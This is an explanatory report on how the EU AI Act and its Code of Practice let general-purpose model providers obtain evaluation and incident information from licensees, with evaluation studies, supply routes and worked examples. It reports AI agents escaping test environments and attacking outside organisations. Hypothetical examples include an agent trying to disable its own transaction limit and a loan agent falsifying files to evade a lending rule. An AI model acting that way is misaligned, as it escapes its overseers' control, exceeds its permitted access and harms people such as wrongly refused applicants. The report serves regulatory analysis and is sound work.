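# What providers of general-purpose AI models can require from licensees for systemic-risk evaluation

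## Who provides, licenses and builds on a general-purpose AI model?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The European Union regulates such models through its AI Act of June 2024. For the most capable models, the Act requires the company behind the model (the provider) to assess and reduce the large-scale risks the model poses. Some of these risks arise in products that the provider neither makes nor sees. Another company may connect the model to a payment system or laboratory software, train it further, or switch off a safeguard, and the model may then do things it never did in the provider's own tests. The companies that build and run those products are best placed to notice this. The Act only partly specifies how far the provider can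 require them to share what they know.

### Models, systems and the companies around them

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. An AI system is the working product, which takes input and produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and a model is the trained component inside it. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, adds that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

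Suppose company A trains a model and sells access to it. Company B puts the model behind a chat window, gives it a customer database and a tool for issuing refunds, and sells the result to banks as a customer-service agent. One of those banks, C, runs the agent on its website. Article 3 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with this year's changes marked, defines their roles. A is the provider of the model because it developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name. It would still be the provider if it had someone else develop the model or offered it for free. B is a downstream provider because it supplies an AI system that integrates a model. C is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority.

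If B also trains the model further on its own call transcripts, it becomes a downstream modifier. It may then count as the provider of a general-purpose model itself, though only for its modification, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. The European Commission uses a test based on computing power to decide when a modifier counts as a provider.

These roles depend on what a company does, so one company can hold several. The definition of a downstream provider explicitly covers a company that builds a product on its own model, so OpenAI is both the provider of its GPT models and the downstream provider of ChatGPT. Such a company can monitor its own product directly. Monitoring is harder when the downstream provider is another company, which under the same definition obtains the model from another entity "based on contractual relations".

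That phrase is the closest Article 3 comes to mentioning a licence. "Licensee" is not defined in the article's 68 numbered definitions or in the two for smaller companies that the legislature added in 2026. The word is also missing from the Act's definition of "operator", which covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. It comes from contracts and from the Code of Practice, the voluntary EU code for model providers, and doesn't correspond to any one statutory role. B is A's licensee, but the bank normally isn't, because its contract is with B. A reporting duty in A's licence therefore binds B, and binds the bank only if B passes it on, even though the bank may be the first to see the agent misbehave. A private person who chats with A's own app has accepted A's terms and so is a licensee, but is not a deployer, because the Act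 excludes personal, non-professional use from that role.

### Three supply routes

The most direct way to supply a model is through the provider's own interface. B's software sends a request to A's servers, which run the model and return an answer. A can log requests, refuse them or close B's account. But A sees only what passes through the interface, so it may not know whether B's software acted on an answer or a person checked it first.

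A cloud company can also act as an intermediary between the model provider and the customer. Amazon, for instance, sells access to Anthropic's Claude and several other developers' models through its Bedrock service. The customer deals mainly with the cloud company, which bills for the use, but usually must also accept the model provider's terms. The provider may see very little of the customer's traffic, depending on its agreement with the cloud company.

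On the third route, the provider gives others the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. It may give them to one customer under a negotiated contract or publish them for anyone to download. Those who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, and the provider then learns how they use it only if someone tells it. If the weights are published, the provider may not know who its licensees are.

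Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that want to build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. A company that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk must therefore make the same assessment as one that keeps the model on its own servers, although it can observe far less.

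### Systemic risk and the duties it brings

Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the field advances. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain (the companies from the developer to the final user), which makes licensees' products relevant. The Code of Practice requires signatories to always examine four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

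A model can enter this category if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In practice, classification depends largely on the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

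A common rule of thumb for conventional language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines use a hundredth of the threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a marker for whether a model is general-purpose, as Latham & Watkins note. A provider can try to rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

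Article 55(1) then gives the provider four duties on top of those in Article 53:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or cause harm;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, without undue delay;
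- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A provider can do most of the testing and all of the server security on its own premises. Some risks stem from how the model is used, however, and much of that use happens elsewhere. The duty to report serious incidents raises the same problem, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads, for example, to a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The model provider therefore has to report on events in systems, many of which belong to other companies.

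Article 53 makes information flow from the provider of a model to the companies that build on it, rather than from them to the provider. The European Commission explains in its published questions and answers that these downstream providers need to understand the model to integrate it and to meet their own obligations.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act states these duties in a few lines. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the AI Office published on 10 July 2025, explains them in more detail. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to repeat their full risk assessment when the model's use or its integration into AI systems changes substantially, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They also commit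 to report serious incidents by tight deadlines, as short as two days when an incident affects critical infrastructure. Both commitments are hard to meet if nobody downstream tells the provider about these changes and incidents.

The Code is not legally binding. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed it on 1 August 2025, and providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard appears. Signing the Code doesn't give a provider the formal presumption of conformity that following such a standard would. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that signatories can still be fined, although the AI Office will take their commitments into account when setting the amount. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The firm expects the AI Office to look for measures comparable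 to the Code's, but says that insisting on the Code itself would undermine its voluntary nature.

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Companies may sign single chapters, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the one on safety and security. Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Article 55 still applies to Meta, but because it didn't sign, it has to make its own case for how it complies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also large cloud resellers of other companies' models, but their signatures cover them only as providers of their own models, not as resellers.

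### Dates, amendments and enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties only on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

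A week before that date, on 27 July 2026, the first amendments to the Act took effect. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed 36 articles and added six, according to Holistic AI's *EU AI Act*. It drew the most attention for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but it changed little of substance for general-purpose models. The 10^25 threshold, the four duties of Article 55(1), and the definitions of provider, downstream provider and systemic risk did not change.

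The more relevant changes concern supervision. The AI Office already had sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission's Omnibus proposal sought to extend its remit over AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would then supervise both the model and the product when one company builds both, but supervision would remain split between EU and national authorities when they come from different companies.

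The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September. Mätzler's date seems more reliable because the firm was closer to the event. The AI Office also opened a channel for downstream providers to complain about a model provider's compliance, but these complaints go to the regulator, so they don't directly give the model provider the information it lacks.

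Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, reminding providers in September that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or even recall models.

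In October, the AI Office followed with requests specific to the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said they covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", in a statement that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays from Euronews. A provider would need its licensees most for monitoring use. But the incidents began in the companies' own tests, which raises a different legal problem. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit well with an agent that has escaped from a test.

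The Commission may still investigate both companies. It is preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

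## What does a model provider need to learn from its licensees?

A provider that tests its model before release has to guess how other companies will use it. Company B, which built the banks' customer-service agent, knows how large a refund the agent can issue without a person's approval, but company A, which made the model, may not. A few mistaken refunds do little harm, but A could also be unaware that B had connected the model to a DNA synthesiser or a tool for scanning networks.

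*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers can't fully anticipate a model's risks, because some arise only when the model runs with particular tools in a particular setting. It opens with Anthropic's attempt to have Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money in the first month. Anthropic then improved the model and its oversight, and the business did much better in the company's own offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is only an anecdote, and bad luck may have played a part, but nobody at Anthropic would have predicted these failures from the results in its own offices.

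A provider doesn't need to know everything about its licensees' business. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers can deal with some risks better by changing the model itself, for instance so that it doesn't repeat sensitive training data.

### Five kinds of information

Licensees can give a provider five kinds of useful information. Each has a place in the risk assessment that the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out for models with systemic risk, although the Code doesn't list them together. Several belong in the Model Report, in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

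| Kind of information | What company B might know | Where it enters the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Integrations: tools, scaffold, autonomy | The agent reads the customer database and issues refunds under €500 on its own | Tests must match the expected use context (Appendix 3.2); tool access and autonomy are possible sources of risk (Appendix 1.3.3) |
| Scale and type of use | Forty banks run the agent, and some also use it to give investment advice | The number of users is a possible source of risk (Appendix 1.3.3); the Model Report describes actual and expected use (Measure 7.1) |
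| Modifications | After further training on call transcripts, the model refuses fewer requests | A material change through further training is a ground for updating the Model Report (Measure 7.6) |
| The licensee's own test results | In B's tests, one customer in fifty could talk the agent into revealing another customer's data | Evidence that the provider's tests don't hold up in real use is a ground for an update (Measure 7.6) |
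| Incidents and near misses | The agent tried to switch off its own transaction limit, and a bank employee stopped it | Both feed into the list of risks (Measure 2.1) and are grounds for an update (Measure 7.6) |

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss has no victim and rarely makes the news, so the licensee may be the only one who knows about it.

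The five kinds of information are most useful in combination. A provider can learn little from a licensee's test score unless it also knows which tools the model had, how long it could work and whether the licensee had trained it further. The number of users matters more for an agent that acts unsupervised than for a spell checker.

### How the Code uses this information

A signatory starts by listing the risks that could stem from its model. Appendix 1.3.3 names 13 possible sources of risk that lie largely in the model's circumstances rather than its abilities, such as its access to tools, the degree of human oversight, and the number of business users and end-users. End-users include people who use the model inside another company's product, so A's include the bank customers who chat with B's agent. A can count B's requests but can't infer the number of users from them, because the same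 volume could come from ten thousand customers or one automated process.

Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards for how thoroughly a signatory must draw out what its model can do when testing it. The signatory must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. It must also match the "expected use context", for example by giving the model equivalent tools or an equivalent scaffold, the software that lets a model act in several steps. To work out that context, the signatory looks at integrations planned or considered for the model. It also looks at existing integrations of similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

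This condition matters most at launch. A new model has few licensees or none, so the best guide to its future use is what companies have built on comparable models, including those of other providers. A provider that has never asked companies about their integrations knows of fewer and, on a literal reading, has less to test. Measure 10.1 has a similar limit. Signatories must keep a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". The Code also doesn't specify whose plans count, so it's unclear whether a provider must allow for a product that a licensee is designing but hasn't mentioned.

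However, a provider gains only a limited advantage from not asking its licensees for information. Whatever it knows about them, it must still use state-of-the-art techniques under Appendix 3.2 to minimise under-elicitation, which means failing to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which makes deliberate ignorance hard to defend. Under Measure 7.3, they must explain in the Model Report their uncertainties and assumptions about the model's use and integration. If A's assessment assumes that a person will approve every payment, A must tell the AI Office, and that assumption may then turn out to be wrong for B's product.

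Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The listed grounds include changes in use or integration, new tools, further training and more computing power at the time of use. The signatory must complete the update and the new risk assessment behind it within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the change. Its most capable models generally need an updated report every six months anyway. If nobody tells A about B's new product, and A's post-market monitoring misses it, even that scheduled report may repeat the old assumption.

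### What the provider sees on each supply route

A provider can see the most when licensees use the model through the provider's own interface. Each request contains the instructions to the model, the relevant conversation and usually a description of every tool the model may call, because the model needs these to answer. The provider can therefore reconstruct much of the scaffold from its logs. It also knows how much computation each licensee buys. If it offers further training as a service, it runs the training itself and can inspect the data.

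The logs still don't show what happens outside the interface, such as checks by a person or by a rival's model. A also doesn't know how many people share B's account, unless B labels their requests separately. If B sends only the difficult questions to A's model and the rest to a cheaper one, A sees an unrepresentative sample of the product's requests.

Zero-retention contracts remove much of this record. Under such a contract, the provider agrees not to store prompts and outputs once it has returned an answer, which appeals to businesses with confidential data. The provider can still run automatic filters on each request and see from billing how much the licensee uses the model. But its staff can't reread last month's conversations after an incident, or notice that someone has spread an attack over weeks of harmless-looking requests. Depending on its terms, a contract may let the provider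 keep material that its filters flag, or use privacy-preserving analysis to recover some overall usage patterns.

When a cloud company stands between the provider and its licensees, the provider may learn little more than total usage volumes. Sometimes there is another intermediary as well. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 is available inside Cortex AI, a service of the data company Snowflake, whose customers can use it to build applications. Those customers know what their applications do, but Google may have to go through Snowflake to ask them anything.

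When licensees hold the weights, the provider has no logs. If it published the weights, it may have download figures, and it can examine modified versions that people upload to public platforms. Those uploads are a poor sample because a company has little reason to upload a version it sells.

On all three routes, the provider sees the licensee's own test results only if the licensee shares them. Incidents are only slightly easier for the provider to discover, because logs may contain the output that led to an incident, but the harm usually happens elsewhere.

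### How much does context change the results?

Information about integrations is useful to a provider mainly if a model performs differently from one product to another. Several researchers have tested whether it does by keeping the model fixed and changing the rest of the system.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds. The simplest was a loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a complete plan before it started. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56 percent right in the simple loop and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater.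 These figures exclude attempts disrupted by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves the largest gap between scaffolds to 14 points. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 4 to 6 points between scaffolds.

The simple loop also came with different tools, such as a web browser instead of a search function, so the 28-point gap reflects both the scaffold and the tools. That weakens the experiment as a study of scaffolds, but it matters less to a provider, because its licensees' products are likely to differ from its own tests in both scaffold and tools. On the harder questions, the most capable of the three Anthropic models had the largest gap, although Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffold.

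Computing budgets can also affect test results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute let models use far more tokens than published tests usually allow. On 12 expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt raised the average success rate across six models by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Bigger budgets added almost nothing on medical questions and little on two software benchmarks whose budgets were already generous.

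The same researchers also looked at 71 hacking tasks, which bear more directly on systemic risk. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The scores are somewhat inflated because the models could submit many answers and were told whether each was correct. Even so, a provider that stops its tests earlier will underestimate what a well-funded licensee or attacker can get out of the model.

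Even the hardware can affect a model's score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six limits on computing resources. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, and some from approaches that only work with plenty of memory. On SWE-bench, a set of software problems, five times the memory added just 1.54 points.

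Other comparisons found little effect. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same models in METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Neither product made a statistically significant difference. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5 percent. METR didn't find this very surprising, since people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests leave the model to work alone.

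Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found modest differences in success when they ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A scaffold might therefore make an attack much cheaper without making it much more likely to succeed, and a provider that looked only at success rates would miss this. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports larger effects on a version of SWE-bench, where changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent.

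All of these experiments measured what models can do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safely they behave, using 60,112 scored tests of six models for bias, untruthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits a task into pieces and hands them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because the pieces no longer included the multiple-choice answers. Its effect also varied by model. In the flattery test, it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, although the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation across all the results.

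The effects range from zero to 28 points depending on the model, the task and the tools, so a provider can't add a standard correction to its own scores. It seems to have the most to learn from licensees that give the model something the provider's tests lacked, such as an unusual tool or a much larger budget, and less from the many that run it in an ordinary coding scaffold. This is partly a guess, because none of these experiments made the comparison that would settle it, between a provider's own risk tests and an independent licensee's product.

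### An invented example: the security-testing firm

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a firm licenses a model's weights, builds an agent that looks for weaknesses in its customers' computer networks, and sells the agent to 3,000 businesses. The model's provider has signed the Code, which requires it to define measurable risk tiers. Its tier for cyberattacks begins at a success rate of 20 percent on a certain kind of hacking task. The model succeeds on 12 of 100 tasks in the provider's own tests, but on 31 of the same 100 when it uses the firm's tools.

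A hundred tasks are only a sample of all the tasks the provider could have chosen, so both rates are uncertain. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, an approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the two sets of tests, this gives:

Provider's tools: 0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) = 0.12 ± 0.064, or 5.6% to 18.4%

Firm's tools: 0.31 ± 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 100) = 0.31 ± 0.091, or 21.9% to 40.1%

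Without the firm's information, the provider would have concluded that its model was below the tier, because its entire interval is under 20 percent. The firm's result reverses that conclusion, because the entire second interval is above 20 percent.

The provider's result was close. The simple formula is rough at low success rates, and the more accurate Wilson interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. Measure 4.1 also requires signatories to include a safety margin for uncertainties such as under-elicitation, so a cautious provider might have treated 12 successes as too many. But more tests of the same kind would have made the provider more confident in the wrong answer, because the interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not for missing tools. With 120 successes on 1,000 tasks, it would have narrowed to between 10.0% and 14.0%.

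Reaching the tier wouldn't automatically force the provider to withdraw the model. The provider's safety framework must describe in advance which safeguards each tier requires. If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it can restrict the model or add safeguards, then assess the risk again. But here the weights are already on the firm's servers, so a new filter on the provider's interface wouldn't affect the firm's agent.

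The 3,000 customers raise the risk without changing the success rate, because a criminal has many more chances to steal a login or pose as a customer than if the firm had kept the agent in its laboratory. Other facts about the firm could lower the provider's estimate of the risk. For example, if the agent only attacks networks after their owners have proved ownership, it's harder to misuse than the provider would expect from the score alone.

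Appendix 3.2 already requires the provider to match the skill of likely attackers. If the firm's tools are standard programs that any hacker can download, the provider should have found the 31 percent itself, and its tests were poor. But if the firm has spent ten years building a private collection of attack techniques, the provider probably couldn't have reproduced them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) recommends that an organisation take on the risk-assessment tasks for which it has substantially better information than others in the value chain. On that principle, the firm would run these tests and share the results, and could keep its tools secret.

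Besides the score of 31, the provider would still need to know what kinds of tools the agent had, how many tokens it could use on each task and whether the firm had trained the model further. It would also want records of the individual runs, because the firm may have developed its agent on the same 100 tasks, which would inflate the score.

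## What does the AI Act oblige downstream companies to disclose, and to whom?

The AI Act doesn't oblige the security-testing firm in the invented example to tell the model's provider that its agent succeeds on 31 of 100 hacking tasks, even though the provider counted only 12 successes. The Act's many duties to share information generally require model providers to inform their customers, users of certain AI systems to inform the makers of those systems, or these companies to inform public authorities. Several apply only to high-risk AI systems, a category that covers both safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

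| Article | Who must act | Who receives the information | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(b), Annex XII | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that intend to build on the model | Capabilities, limitations, technical requirements, licence | August 2025 |
| 55(1)(c) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
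| 25(4) | Supplier of a model or other component, together with the maker of the high-risk system | Maker of the high-risk system | Whatever the maker needs in order to comply | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | The system's provider and the authorities | Risks and serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | The same provider, which collects the data | The system's performance in use | August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
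| 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authorities | Serious incidents | August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
| 91 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Commission, on request | Documentation and anything else needed to check compliance | August 2026 |
| 92 | Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Office, on request | Access to the model for evaluation | August 2026 |

### From the model provider to the companies that build on the model

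In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the information a model provider gives under Article 53(1)(b) must enable the companies that receive it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII, which include the model's intended tasks, its licence and acceptable use policy, its size and architecture, the origin of its training data, and how it can interact with outside hardware and software. The provider may protect its trade secrets.

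Under Annex XI, the provider of a model with systemic risk must document its tests and their results for the AI Office, but Annex XII doesn't require it to give those results to customers. The general requirement to explain capabilities and limitations may still oblige the provider to reveal some results, and many providers publish them anyway. Access to these results affects what licensees can usefully report. The security-testing firm can recognise that its 31 successes are new information for the provider only if it knows that the provider counted 12.

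Both annexes require a description of the types of AI systems into which the model can be integrated, but not a list of the products that actually contain it. The Commission can amend the annexes as technology develops and might add such a list. But the annexes only specify what the model provider must document, so an amendment couldn't oblige licensees to supply the information for it.

A similar gap affects the Annex XIII criteria, which the Commission uses to designate models as posing systemic risk. One criterion is the number of registered end-users. Another is high impact on the EU market, which is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A can count its own business customers, but it depends on B for the number of people who use the model through B's product.

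Article 25(4) creates a stronger duty when the product is a high-risk system. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the maker of such a system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. Companies that publish free and open-source tools or components are exempt, but the exemption has never covered general-purpose models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added AI models to the article's list of things supplied and made breaches of the duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

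Both companies must take part in the agreement, but its purpose under the Act is to help only B, the maker of the high-risk system. A therefore can't use Article 25(4) to demand test results or incident reports from B in return, though it can propose such terms when they negotiate the agreement. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The 2026 amendment left that provision unchanged, so it still mentions only tools, services, components and processes. A model could count as a component, but it's unclear whether the AI Office would write terms for model licences.

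Article 25(2) also requires disclosure to the downstream company. When that company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The article doesn't require the downstream company to explain its changes to the original provider.

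The legislature had some reason to concentrate on the needs of downstream companies. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for makers of recruitment software. Their example is a system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The system's maker is responsible for its compliance, but Punzi and colleagues conclude that the maker may struggle to get the necessary technical evidence from the model's provider, both before and after launch.

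### From deployers to system providers and authorities

Deployers have to report back only on high-risk systems. Under Article 26(5), they must monitor these systems according to the instructions for use and, "where relevant", inform the provider in accordance with Article 72. If a deployer has reason to believe a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must alert the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend its use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities.

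Deployers' duty to report on ordinary performance is vague. Article 72 requires the system's provider to collect and analyse data about the system throughout its lifetime, including data that "may be provided by deployers". Article 26(5) refers to Article 72 for the details, but Article 72 doesn't specify what deployers must send or how often. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, due by 2 September 2027, may clarify this. Article 72 also requires the system's provider to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. A model provider would find that analysis useful, but the article doesn't give model providers a right to a copy.

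Article 73 requires the system's provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they occurred. The provider generally has at most 15 days to report, but 10 after a death and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that delays telling the provider can use up the time the provider has to report. The national authority must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident.

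Most of these disclosure obligations do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 25 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed high-risk purpose and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the legislature also postponed the rules that define that category. The Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly.

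Suppose that in 2028 company B launches a second agent, which assesses loan applicants for banks. Bank C discovers that the agent has falsified applicants' files to get around a lending rule, and that hundreds of people from one ethnic group have wrongly been refused loans. C must immediately tell B and then the authorities. B must report within 15 days and investigate, and the national authority must notify the Commission. Nobody has to tell A, whose model falsified the files, even though Article 55(1)(c) requires A to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.

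The Commission's AI Office could therefore hear of the incident before A does. Article 73 doesn't require the Office to inform A, and Article 78 requires it to protect any trade secrets in the report. B might well ask A for help with its investigation, and their agreement under Article 25(4) might entitle B to that help. But B would decide how much to explain. It might also fix the problem in its own software or switch to another model without telling A why.

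If B's customer-service agent falsified files in the same way, these reporting duties wouldn't apply, because handling refunds isn't a high-risk purpose. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, whereas systemic risk depends on what a model can do, so the two categories can differ widely for AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems but aren't necessarily high-risk, and argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. The security-testing agent doesn't appear to have a listed high-risk purpose either, although cyberattacks are one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always examine.

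### When does a customer have to inform the model provider?

A customer must report to the provider of the model if that provider also made the high-risk product. For example, if company A builds recruitment software on its own model and sells it to an employer, the employer must report risks and serious incidents to A under Article 26(5). The duty arises because A made the software, so the employer would have to report to A even if the software ran on another company's model. The employer doesn't have to share its own tests or describe the tools it has connected, unless they reveal a risk or an incident.

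This exception is narrower for general-purpose assistants such as chatbots. Under Article 25(1)(c), a company is treated as the provider of an assistant if it changes the assistant's intended purpose in a way that makes it a high-risk system. An employer that sets up A's chatbot to rank job applicants may therefore have to report incidents to the authorities itself. A might have to help the employer comply, but the employer wouldn't have to report to A.

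A licensee could also owe A information under Article 25(4) if it supplied a tool for one of A's own high-risk systems, but then it would be acting as A's supplier. Apart from these cases, none of the articles in the table obliges a licensee to give evaluation information to the provider of a general-purpose model.

### What can the Commission demand, and from whom?

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that a model provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if the Office wants to investigate systemic risks. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Both articles refer only to the model's provider,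 so they don't apply to a licensee unless it has become a model provider itself, for instance by modifying the model.

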